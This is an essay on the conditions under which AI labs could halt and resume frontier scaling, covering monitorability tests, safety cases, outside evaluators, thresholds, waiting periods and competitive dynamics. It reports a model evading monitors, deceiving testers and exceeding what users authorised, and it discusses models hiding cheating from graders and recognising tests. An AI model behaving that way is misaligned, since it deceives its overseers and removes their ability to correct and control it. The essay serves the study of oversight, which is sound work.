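Astra's design may make matters worse. It uses a looped transformer, in which information passes through the same layers several times before the model writes the next word. This lets it do more of its calculation without leaving any text to read. Forkast describes Astra's internal traces as much less legible as a result. Several experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about other labs copying the technique and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

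OpenAI's essay of 30 November suggested monitorability as the main test for passing a first limit on perplexity. A lab could make that test fairly precise. Northfield, for example, might promise to resume only if its monitors catch at least 95 percent of several hundred planted sabotage attempts made by a model told to hide them, and raise false alarms on fewer than one in 100 ordinary tasks. Passing would be positive evidence that the monitors work, which a lack of alarms alone is not. If the monitors caught all of 300 varied attempts, the upper bound on the share they miss would be about 1 percent.

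Training against such a condition could ruin it, since a model that loses reward whenever its reasoning mentions cheating may learn to cheat without mentioning it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends hiding a model's reasoning from the automatic graders that score its work in training. The condition also does not cover the response to what is detected. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aimed in August to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and that staff would then pause the activity unless they established within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. A fast agent could do considerable damage in an hour, so Northfield should test whether it can stop a planted attack as well as notice it.

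### Making the case before the model exists

Before a training run, a lab has to make a safety argument about a model it has not built. Tests on the previous model help only as far as the two models are alike. An agent can also do harm from inside the lab's research systems long before the product is finished. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman said in September that older safety frameworks had focused mainly on deploying finished models. OpenAI now writes a safety case before each reinforcement-learning run it expects will make a frontier model meaningfully more capable.

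A lab can partly fill the gap with forecasts. Suppose Northfield trains several small models and uses them to predict that the new model will find between 15 and 25 percent of the flaws in a standard set of programs a quarter of the way through the full run. If it finds 35 percent, training should stop even if that level of ability is harmless, because the argument for continuing relied on a forecast that has failed. Forecasts work best for abilities that someone has thought to measure, and Pachocki's account of how new abilities appeared at OpenAI gives little reason to expect that Northfield will have thought of them all.

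A lab can replace forecasts with results during training by testing checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights. OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the sandboxes and other systems that contain them. A checkpoint is a much better attacker than last year's model, but the barriers must later hold against a model that has trained for longer. If hacking ability doubles over a six-week run, it grows by about 12 percent between weekly tests, compared with 100 percent by the end of the run if the lab tests only at the start.

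Staged permissions reduce how much the lab has to prove at once. Northfield might have to show only that it can safely train a future model for two more weeks on machines with no internet connection, not that the model will be safe everywhere. The permission would expire after those two weeks. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before outsiders can use it. Each stage produces some evidence for the next. But a model in a sealed environment has few opportunities to do harm, so a good record there only modestly supports giving it more access.

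OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) went further and said that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing *any* frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability makes it harder to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

The guidelines cover three areas:

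- Technical safeguards: labs should avoid rewarding models for cheating in training, contain them, and monitor them as they act. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds for this that block further work.
- Operations: staff should write down their dissent and imagine how the run might fail. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says that several senior managers should each be able to veto a run, among them the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically.
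- Investigations: labs should find the root causes of misaligned behaviour and trace every use of the affected model, including any data it produced for other models.

The veto is the best part of this arrangement as a condition for lifting a halt. One unconvinced manager can keep a run halted, so those who want to continue must convince all three. But the managers work for the same company, and their three vetoes offer less protection if the same commercial pressure affects them all.

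The guidelines also leave out pretraining, internal deployment and public deployment. Starting with reinforcement learning makes some sense, because that is where models learn to act and can first cause trouble as agents. But Pachocki attributes surprising new abilities mainly to pretraining. A lab could follow the guidelines fully and still pretrain a much stronger model before anyone had to write a case.

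They are also more a description of good practice than an argument. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought that completing every item would put labs far ahead of where they were, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted labs to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when something prevented it. He is right on both points. A lab can complete a checklist and still miss a danger nobody listed, whereas a safety case requires it to explain why the listed protections are enough.

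Anthropic's Risk Reports must reach a conclusion, but one that rests on a model's benefits or on marginal risk should not be grounds for ending a halt, because a reader could accept it fully and still think the model unsafe. Anthropic's February assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 looks more like a safety case, since it made one specific claim, that the model had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting its doubts about that claim, but given those doubts, an examiner applying the strict standard would probably also have asked for an argument based on safeguards.

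### What makes a case credible

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* raises the objection that the format may reward motivated reasoning over an objective look at the risk, since people who set out to argue that a model is safe may do so whether or not it is. Clymer expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking among researchers, which a lab could get without showing anyone the document. But if a safety case is used to end a halt, outsiders need some protection against a persuasive but bad one.

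The lab should therefore state its claims, and the results that would refute them, before testing begins. Otherwise it can keep testing until the model passes. If a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of passing a flawed test, and Northfield is allowed ten attempts with small changes between them, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If Northfield then reported only the last attempt, the pass would be almost no evidence of safety. Registering the test beforehand and publishing the number of attempts would mostly remove this problem.

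The test must also be one that a model could realistically fail. OpenAI evidently ran such tests on GPT-6.1 Astra, because it cancelled the planned release after finding more deception than in the previous model and a greater tendency to exceed what users had authorised. When every model passes a test on schedule, outsiders can't tell whether the models are safe or the test is easy. One remedy is for the lab to plant faults in a few models and include them in the testing, without telling the testers which ones they are.

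Independent testers can supply some of the doubt that employees may lack, if they have enough access to find what the lab missed. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the plan for Apollo Research. Six people will spend four months examining these claims about OpenAI's models:

- training did not encourage subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions
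- strong tests and deliberate attacks do not produce it
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

These are good claims because Apollo could conclude that any of them is false. Astra's behavior under pressure to evade monitors already casts some doubt on the claim about detection. That doubt also affects the claim about internal use, because a lack of observed attempts means little if the monitors would have missed them. Apollo should therefore establish whether detection works before relying much on the lack of observed attempts.

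When a lab and its chosen testers publish their reasoning, other people can find mistakes in it. Apollo plans two reports that will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not only because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of how Astra evaded the monitors could help others evade them. In that case, a second group of testers should see the hidden evidence and say whether it supports the conclusion.

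A lab should also disclose its failures, including those it has fixed, so that readers can compare its past safety arguments with what happened afterwards. OpenAI did this when it admitted that internal use had exposed failures its tests had missed, and when it published Astra's poor monitorability results the day it released the model. These disclosures make the company's other claims more believable, though they also make its tests look less reliable.

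### Systems more capable than their examiners

Sceptics think that even a case meeting all these criteria would fail for a system much more capable than the people examining it. The argument that the system is unable to cause serious harm would plainly be false. The argument from safeguards would rely on barriers designed by less capable people, and the argument from trust would rely on behaviour that the system could produce because it knows what its examiners want to see. Weaker models may have behaved well only because they couldn't get away with anything else, so evidence from them doesn't settle the matter.

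People who run labs share some of this worry. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate* quotes Pachocki as writing in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI's November essay argues that a system far beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if it were perfectly aligned. If so, no amount of evidence about the system's intentions would be enough, and a lab would also need to limit the system's abilities.

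Defenders of safety cases can reply that checking is often easier than doing. A person who could never find a difficult proof can check it line by line, and a machine without a network connection can't send a message over the network, however capable its software is. Examiners can also use other AI systems. AISI has sketched a safety case based on debate, in which models argue against each other so that a human judge can spot errors in a subject no human has mastered. And a lab can advance in small steps, so that each new model is only slightly stronger than the models and tools that examine it.

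The reply is fairly convincing for narrow claims. Northfield could show, with evidence an outsider might reasonably accept, that a model somewhat stronger than today's will stay inside a sealed cluster for two weeks. The reply is much less convincing for a model with wide access to the world, because people can't check line by line what such a model does in thousands of companies. Taking small steps also relies on ability growing smoothly. Pachocki's mathematics models improved suddenly, and examiners might miss an equally sudden improvement in a model's ability to deceive them.

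Anyone who believes that no evidence could ever be enough is proposing a permanent limit and should write it as one. Sceptics who think only that today's evidence is inadequate can accept a condition for resuming scaling that nobody yet knows how to meet. For the strongest models, that condition might require a monitoring method that works even when the model is trying to defeat it and doesn't depend on the model writing down its thoughts. No lab has shown that it has such a method, so a lab that adopted this condition would have to accept that a halt might last for years.

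## Committing before the science is mature

Before a lab promises a halt that might last for years, it will want to know that the test triggering it measures the right thing, and nobody can give it much assurance yet. The lab may choose a threshold for the wrong danger, or require safeguards that turn out to be impossible or unnecessary. If crossing the threshold is expensive, its leaders will be tempted not to admit crossing it, and staff may work to satisfy the wording of the rule instead of reducing the risk. Karnofsky ran into most of these problems while working on Anthropic's policy, and they are the best scientific reasons for a lab not to bind itself.

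### Thresholds for the wrong danger

Some early frameworks referred to autonomous replication, in which an AI system spreads across the internet and funds itself, perhaps through fraud. Painter (2025), who leads METR's policy team and helped several companies write their thresholds, says in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* that he has since come to worry more about models that can automate AI research. The models also changed quickly. According to Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, they went in four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

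A lab that has named the wrong danger can revise its list later. Painter's newer threshold is also less of a guess than the old one, because it covers dangers that nobody has listed. Once AI systems can improve themselves, a lab can no longer be very confident about what they will be unable to do.

A lab that decides later can also focus on the wrong danger. Williams and Freund note that when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it removed the references to cyber operations, a capability it had been assessing. Later that year, OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, which makes Anthropic's choice look doubtful.

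### Impossible and needless safeguards

Anthropic staff disagreed about what the company's ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought the company had to stop even its own skilled engineers from stealing weights they were authorised to use, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such insiders, which made it fairly easy to meet. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would probably have met this lower standard without one of its main new measures, a limit on how fast data could leave its systems.

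Anthropic worked hard on that limit. Karnofsky still thinks it was a reasonable bet, but he worries that the focus on stolen weights drew effort away from duller work that protects against many kinds of attack. Some later evidence fits his worry. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems while delaying its next model in autumn 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But the figure is a poor measure of past neglect. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the company's own models did much of the searching, and better models will find more flaws.

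Level 5, the highest on RAND's security scale, is meant to protect against attacks by the most capable states. RAND says nobody can currently achieve it and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky thinks the necessary measures are currently incompatible with running a fast-moving AI company. For small firms, the problem starts at lower levels. Painter heard from someone who feared having to move an entire team of 30 from research to security.

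None of this makes theft less dangerous. If Northfield can't keep out a foreign intelligence service, it can stop or say publicly that it accepts the risk, but it shouldn't conclude that a safeguard is unnecessary because it is difficult. Partial protection is also possible. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic promised that if it couldn't put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. A lab can avoid most needless safeguards by requiring a result and letting its engineers choose the measures.

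### Admitting that a threshold has been reached

The pressure Karnofsky felt to declare Anthropic's models below their thresholds was likely to grow. The company's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next major thresholds within two years. Under the old policy, that would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down alone, which Karnofsky thought would badly damage the company and do the public little good. People who believe this have both a selfish and an unselfish reason to conclude that a model is below the threshold.

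Williams and Freund point out that a lab using an escape clause still has an incentive to argue that it is adding little to the existing danger, even when it is adding a lot.

Karnofsky expected people to find it easier to be honest once a bad finding had less serious consequences. Events in November 2026 support him to some extent. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met its AI research threshold, which concerns AI help doubling the pace of progress. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on observations of current models. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. In February, under the old policy, Anthropic had found that a model had not crossed a lower threshold, despite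 its growing doubts. Nine months later, under a policy with no automatic pause, it declared a higher threshold met before it thought any released model had reached it.

The declaration is only modest evidence about the effect of dropping the pause, because other things had also changed. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a company that hides a known risk from investors can face legal trouble. METR also reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

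It also obliged Anthropic to do less, because version 3.0 of the policy replaced the lab's promise to pause with a promise to pursue the relevant goals on its Roadmap. Northfield could use two thresholds to keep more of the consequence without penalizing honesty so heavily. Reaching the first would require a public report and a two-week halt, and only the second would start an open-ended halt. Northfield's leaders would then have less reason to hide the first finding, and outsiders would already be watching by the time the lab approached the second threshold.

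### Meeting the letter of the rule

Karnofsky warns that people who must implement a measure they find unreasonable may try hard to meet its wording and forget its purpose. A company may also depart from the wording to serve the purpose better. Anthropic once replaced the placeholder tasks its policy had specified for testing autonomy with tasks it believed were a stronger test, although on one reading it should have amended the policy first. If it was right about the tasks, keeping to the policy's wording would have meant running a weaker test.

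Looser policies have the same problem. Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the text of the new policy requires a Risk Report or a Roadmap to be good. He hopes that outsiders will compare the documents companies publish and embarrass the companies whose documents are poor. A stop condition could benefit from the same scrutiny. The lab would state the purpose of each test alongside the test, and an outside reviewer could approve a replacement that served the purpose better.

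### A rule and discretion over 100 training runs

Early rules make mistakes, but so do leaders who decide case by case. Suppose Northfield will carry out 100 training runs, of which 10 are dangerous and 90 are safe. Let *M* be the cost of missing a dangerous run and *H* the cost of halting a safe one. The figures in this table are invented:

| | Dangerous runs missed | Safe runs halted | Total cost |
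|---|---|---|---|
| Early rule | 3 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 3*M* + 18*H* |
| Discretion | 6 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 6*M* + 2*H* |

The rule is better if 3*M* + 18*H* is less than 6*M* + 2*H*, that is, if *M* is more than 16/3, or about 5.3, times *H*. If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a needless halt, the rule leads to 78 units of harm and discretion leads to 122. If it is only three times as bad, the rule leads to 27 units and discretion to 20.

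The rule would be unpopular even where it was clearly better. Northfield would halt 25 runs under it, 18 of them false alarms. With discretion, it would halt only six, four of them correctly. Staff would see a false alarm every few months under the rule, but they might never see evidence of the three extra dangers it caught, because the halts would have prevented the harm.

People dispute all the inputs, including how many runs are dangerous. If only one run in 100 were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, a missed danger would have to be about 59 times as bad as a needless halt to justify the rule. If 30 in 100 were dangerous, it would have to be only about 1.4 times as bad.

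The comparison also depends on how quickly the rule becomes outdated. If it missed five dangerous runs instead of three, the break-even figure would rise from 5.3 to 16, and if it missed six, discretion would be better whatever the costs. The figures for discretion are just as uncertain. Someone who trusts Northfield's leaders might expect them to miss only three dangerous runs, which would leave the rule with no advantage, while someone who thinks they will give in to commercial pressure might expect them to miss nine.

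People disagree most about the costs. Someone worried about human extinction will put *M* thousands of times higher than *H* and accept almost any rule that catches more dangers. Labs tend to put *H* higher than outsiders do, partly because a halt could hand the lead to a less careful competitor. Adding up the costs assumes that Northfield survives each mistake and goes on to the next run. If one missed danger could end the series, the average cost over 100 runs is a poor guide.

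### Whether poor measurement favours caution

Anthropic says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that uncertainty about its own models left it with a weak case for industry-wide action and a weak case that going ahead was safe. Karnofsky calls this situation a grey zone and expects Anthropic to be in it for a long time. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a company would cross before it imposed serious risk, but late enough for governments to take its warnings seriously.

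An uninformative test gives people little reason to change their estimate of the risk. Someone who thought a run had one chance in 10,000 of causing a catastrophe may reasonably carry on, while someone who put the chance at one in ten should want to stop. Poor measurement alone therefore doesn't settle whether to stop, but it does mean that a lab can't use a clean result to reassure people who were already worried.

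There is some support for caution because Northfield could recover more easily from halting a safe run than from continuing a dangerous one. It could resume a halted run when a better test arrives, after losing weeks or months, but it may have no way to recover from a catastrophe. Karnofsky, however, fears that a lab that halts on evidence few other people find convincing would look deluded and have less credibility when it later had a stronger warning to give. That risk is real, but a lab could reduce it by describing the halt beforehand as a routine response to an unclear test.

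Waiting for better science makes sense only if the tests are catching up with the models, and they may be falling behind. Painter described METR's attempt to create research tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours. Models already did roughly as well as people had done in their first two hours, and he expected it to become steadily harder to use failure on such tasks to argue that a model lacked a dangerous ability. His prediction has held up well, since a year later METR couldn't settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. A lab that waits for mature tests before committing may have no rule in place for the models that most need one. It should admit that it doesn't know where to set a threshold, but it can decide now what it will do when the tests give no clear answer.

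### Promises that need no settled threshold

A lab can promise to publish a risk assessment whatever its tests find. Amodei wants the law to require one before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Such a duty can influence decisions even when nobody outside the company reads the assessment closely. Karnofsky recalls that after Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, staff considering weakening a protection often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

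Publishing doesn't stop a training run, though. Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk but defending going ahead would alarm people as much as a pause would. They suggest easy additions, such as minimum staffing for safety goals and board approval for deploying any model above a certain capability. Labs would still have to choose that capability level, but a mistake would only lead to an unnecessary board meeting.

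A default halt is much stronger. Northfield would not start a run unless it could show that it was safe enough, so it would not have to identify the point at which a model becomes dangerous. But it could never start a run in Karnofsky's grey zone, where it could show neither safety nor danger. Northfield could limit the default to its largest runs, or let it lapse after 60 days if the board voted to proceed and published its reasons. That would be weaker than requiring positive evidence of safety, but it would at least prevent the lab from continuing merely because nobody had made a decision.

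Expiry dates can keep labs from relying on outdated tests. If ability doubles every four months, models will be about eight times as capable as those a test was designed for after a year, but only about 2.8 times as capable after six months. Northfield could therefore let each test expire after six months. The duty to halt should continue until the lab has adopted a replacement, because if the whole rule expired, the lab could escape it by doing nothing.

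Notice periods are also short compared with the time labs spend on revisions. Karnofsky began pushing for Anthropic's rewrite in February 2025, and the company adopted it a year later. He mentions this to show that Anthropic can't revise its policy on a whim, but it also suggests that 90 days' public notice would have added little to the burden of revising and would have let critics respond before Anthropic dropped the pause commitment.

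When Anthropic completes or significantly changes a safety goal, it archives the original wording with the date it set the goal, the target date and, at least for its goal of finding flaws in its classifiers, how confident it was of success. Readers can then tell whether the company met a goal or made it easier. A lab could keep the same record for its thresholds.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period avoids most of the measurement problem because it ends after a set number of days. Anthropic's trial keeps each new frontier model out of capability research for its first 14 days. Amodei proposes a longer period set by law, initially 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. It would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities than before, so someone would still have to judge which models qualify.

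Neither version would slow progress very much. Häggström generously assumes that Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control, and that nothing at all advances during each wait. The 14-day rule would then delay that loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development, and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because researchers keep working during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

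Amodei has argued that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay kept growing at the rate between those two results, gaining one year would require a wait of about six months for every new model. These figures are rough because they come from one model of a process nobody has observed. But the explanation for the small effect is convincing. A ban on the newest tool doesn't slow people down much if last month's is nearly as good.

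A waiting period is more useful as time for testing. In 14 days, Anthropic could run automated tests and practise catching planted sabotage, but it couldn't repeat the large laboratory trial of biological help. The results of that trial were still unclear many months after Anthropic had turned on its ASL-3 protections. A better rule would make 14 days the minimum and extend the wait whenever an essential test was unfinished or inconclusive. Amodei's proposed law would let the agency extend the wait, but Anthropic's own trial of the waiting period has no provision for doing so.

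The trial also exempts alignment, safety and security work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and that outsiders can't watch it do so. Embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, could partly fix this by inspecting how staff used the model. A more awkward problem, which evaluators would not fix, is that Anthropic may give a new model safety research or repairs to the company's defences before anyone has had two weeks to test it. A deceptive model could do a lot of damage in that work. During the wait, Northfield would do better to use the new model only in tests of itself, and an older model for other safety work.

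### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Doctors run clinical trials because they don't know whether a treatment is safe and effective. Even so, investigators usually set a stopping rule before a large trial begins. They write down when they will look at the results and how big a difference between the groups would justify stopping.

Investigators do this partly because checking the data repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If a treatment has no effect and they check five times, using a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent. They therefore require stronger evidence at early checks. They often accept weaker evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit.

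An independent committee of doctors and statisticians then applies the boundaries with judgement. Its members can see how each group is doing, while the company paying for the trial normally can't. They may recommend continuing after the results cross a boundary, for instance if many records are incomplete, or stopping earlier because of an unexpected side effect. The company usually makes the final decision.

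A lab could divide the work in the same way. Northfield would set its boundary before training, and a committee would see the test results before the executives did. The committee could halt the run for a danger the rule didn't cover. If it allowed a run to continue past the boundary, it would have to publish its reasons. This would address much of the worry about setting thresholds early, because the committee would still decide whether to halt if a threshold was badly chosen.

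AI testing is harder than drug testing in some important ways. A trial committee can compare deaths among treated patients with deaths in a control group, while Northfield has to infer the chance of a catastrophe from novices' success with a harmless organism or a model's behaviour in a simulation. Patients also join a trial gradually, so the committee may see harm in dozens of people before thousands have taken the drug. An AI lab may not get a smaller disaster as a warning, so it has to set its boundary well before the point of harm.

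Finding the committee may be harder still. Karnofsky writes that an outside reviewer could unfairly criticise a lab over secret details that the lab couldn't discuss in its own defence. Reviewers would also come from a small field where many Anthropic employees have friends, and those employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that employ the reviewers. Medicine has a much larger pool of experts and long experience of managing such conflicts of interest. Even so, Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, so it has found outsiders it will trust with its secrets. To make them resemble a trial committee, Anthropic would also have to agree on a boundary with them before the next training run, and promise to follow their advice or explain publicly why it had not.

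## Halting while competitors continue

Even a committee with access to all of Northfield's secrets could halt only Northfield, and its competitors might keep scaling. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause mainly because of this risk. If a careful lab halts alone, less careful labs may take the lead and leave the world less safe.

Halting could raise the overall risk of a catastrophe, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose either Northfield or a rival will be the first to build an extremely capable system. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent if Northfield is first and 5 percent if the rival is. If Northfield keeps scaling, each has an even chance of being first, so the overall risk is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 percent. If Northfield halts, its chance of being first falls to 20 percent, and the overall risk rises to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2 percent.

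This argument has four premises: Northfield is more careful than its rival, Northfield's lead makes a good outcome more likely, the rival would not slow down if Northfield did, and Northfield's scaling does not speed the rival up.

### Testing the premises

Most labs probably think they are careful, but they can't all be the most careful. Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* against treating the Hugging Face incident as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If the rival's risk were 2 percent instead of 5, a lone halt would raise the overall risk only from 1.5 to 1.8 percent.

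A stop condition also applies only when Northfield has found a problem with its own model. If that finding means that Northfield's risk is now 5 percent as well, the overall risk is 5 percent whichever lab comes first, so halting alone does not increase it.

A lead is useful for safety if the lab is willing to give up some of it. With a six-month lead, Northfield could use four months for testing and still be ahead, but it gains no testing time if it always protects that lead. In his November essay, Amodei gives another reason for wanting to lead: other companies copy the leader's good practices. When recruits join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it. He accepts that this also works, though less powerfully, for a lab that isn't leading. Northfield would therefore lose some,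 but not all, of its influence by halting.

Nobody knows how rivals would respond to a halt. They could take the halted lab's customers and engineers, but might also welcome an excuse to slow down. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's September essay within nine hours. Endorsing an essay is much easier than halting, so this is only weak evidence that they would follow a halt. OpenAI says it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, which suggests that labs are often guessing about one another.

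The premise about speeding up rivals looks the weakest. Amodei himself writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese labs are about six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the American labs so closely. They can train on American models' answers (distillation), use methods American labs have already proved, and hire or spy on people who know the secrets. If Northfield's progress sped up the rival enough to raise both labs' risks by half, the overall risk from continuing would be 4.5 percent, slightly higher than the 4.2 percent from halting.

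Competition is most convincing as a reason to keep scaling when a careful lab has a fairly safe model and a reckless rival close behind. It is a poor reason to continue with a model that has just failed the lab's own tests.

### Marginal risk

A lab that expects its rivals to keep scaling may judge its model by marginal risk, the danger the model adds to what would exist anyway. Absolute risk is the total danger people face.

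Suppose five labs sell models that could each guide a novice through making a pathogen. A terrorist needs only one of them. The chance of an attack is 10 percent if at least one model is available and zero if none is. If Northfield alone withdraws its model, the chance is still 10 percent, so its marginal risk is zero. Each of the other four labs can truthfully say the same, even though the five models together create a 10 percent chance of an attack.

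When each lab creates a separate danger, it is much harder for one lab to excuse continuing by saying that it adds little risk. Suppose each of the five has a 3 percent chance of losing control of a model this year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14.1 percent. Without Northfield it would be 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11.5 percent. Northfield adds about 2.6 percentage points, nearly as much as its own 3 percent risk, so it cannot truthfully call its contribution negligible.

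A lab deciding alone needs to know its marginal risk, because a halt that prevents no attacks may be pointless. But a low marginal risk only means that the lab can't fix the problem alone. A lab that relies on a low figure should also publish the absolute risk and how far it would fall if every lab in the same position halted. In the pathogen example, it would fall from 10 percent to zero, which is a very good reason for a joint halt.

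### Escape clauses

Escape clauses write into policy the argument that a lab should not have to halt while its competitors continue. Anthropic's first policy reserved its clause for an "extreme emergency", but from the second version on, Anthropic could invoke the clause if even one competitor was at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

The later condition is much easier to meet. If Northfield has four rivals, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of being in that position at any time, the chance that at least one is in it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent. Northfield could use its exception most of the time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has gone further and made its competitors' conduct part of what triggers its duty to delay.

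OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This is tighter than Anthropic's second clause in some ways, since OpenAI has to wait for an actual release and announce the adjustment. But the test of overall risk counts only the risk OpenAI would add, so a lab can often pass it once a rival has already raised the risk. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also weaker when the rival has few safeguards.

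A better clause would loosen only the safeguards that the rival has made pointless. If Eastlake, a hypothetical competitor, publishes a model that gives detailed pathogen advice, Northfield gains less by making its own model refuse such questions. But Eastlake's release is no reason to continue training a model that deceives its testers. Northfield could also let any loosening expire after 90 days unless it published new evidence about Eastlake.

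### Two labs deciding whether to halt

A simple game shows why Northfield and Eastlake might both continue even if both would rather halt. The table gives Northfield's payoff first and Eastlake's second. Payoffs include both safety and profit, and higher numbers are better.

| | Eastlake halts | Eastlake continues |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield halts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Northfield continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

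If Eastlake halts, Northfield gets 4 by continuing and 3 by halting. If Eastlake continues, Northfield gets 1 by continuing and 0 by halting. Whatever Eastlake does, Northfield does better by continuing. The same is true for Eastlake, so both continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both halted. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose they agree to halt, and each will resume if it catches the other cheating, which would leave both with 1. Let *d* be the chance of catching a cheat. Cheating then yields *d* × 1 + (1 − *d*) × 4 = 4 − 3*d* on average, while halting yields 3. The halt holds if 4 − 3*d* is less than 3, so *d* must be greater than 1/3, and monitoring could miss more than half of all cheating and still be good enough.

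*d* would have to be much higher if labs cared more about winning. If a lab values winning alone at *W* instead of 4, *d* has to exceed (*W* − 3) ÷ (*W* − 1), which is about 78 percent when *W* is 10 and about 98 percent when *W* is 100. A lab that expects the first superintelligence to capture most of the world economy may have a *W* closer to 100.

Fear of a rival's victory instead lowers the payoff for a lab that halts alone, perhaps from 0 to −10. This makes it riskier to trust a rival to halt, but it doesn't make cheating more attractive to a lab that does trust its rival.

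If *W* is below 3, a lab would rather halt together than win alone, so it has no reason to cheat, but it still needs to know that the other lab will halt. Altman said in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal. If he means it and other leaders agree, labs mostly need reassurance about one another, though their investors may not feel the same way.

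The calculation also assumes that a lab caught cheating loses its whole advantage. If Eastlake has already finished training a stronger model by then and keeps a payoff of 2, cheating yields 4 − 2*d*, and the halt holds only if *d* exceeds one half. If it keeps 3 or more, no monitoring can make the halt hold. Detecting cheating early may therefore matter more than detecting it with certainty.

### Conditional pledges

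A conditional pledge is meant to remove the danger of halting alone. Northfield promises to halt if Eastlake does, and Eastlake promises the same. As long as both keep their promises, they either halt together and get 3 or continue together and get 1. Northfield can safely sign first, because it doesn't have to halt if Eastlake refuses to sign.

OpenAI made an unusual pledge of this kind in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The pledge could end a race between two labs, but only if OpenAI decided that its rival shared its values, and competitors seldom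 believe that of each other.

Staff could also make such a pledge without their employers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes one in which signatories would stop working on AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at each frontier lab signed. A website would keep the names secret until enough people had signed, and meanwhile publish the number of signatures at each lab without naming the lab.

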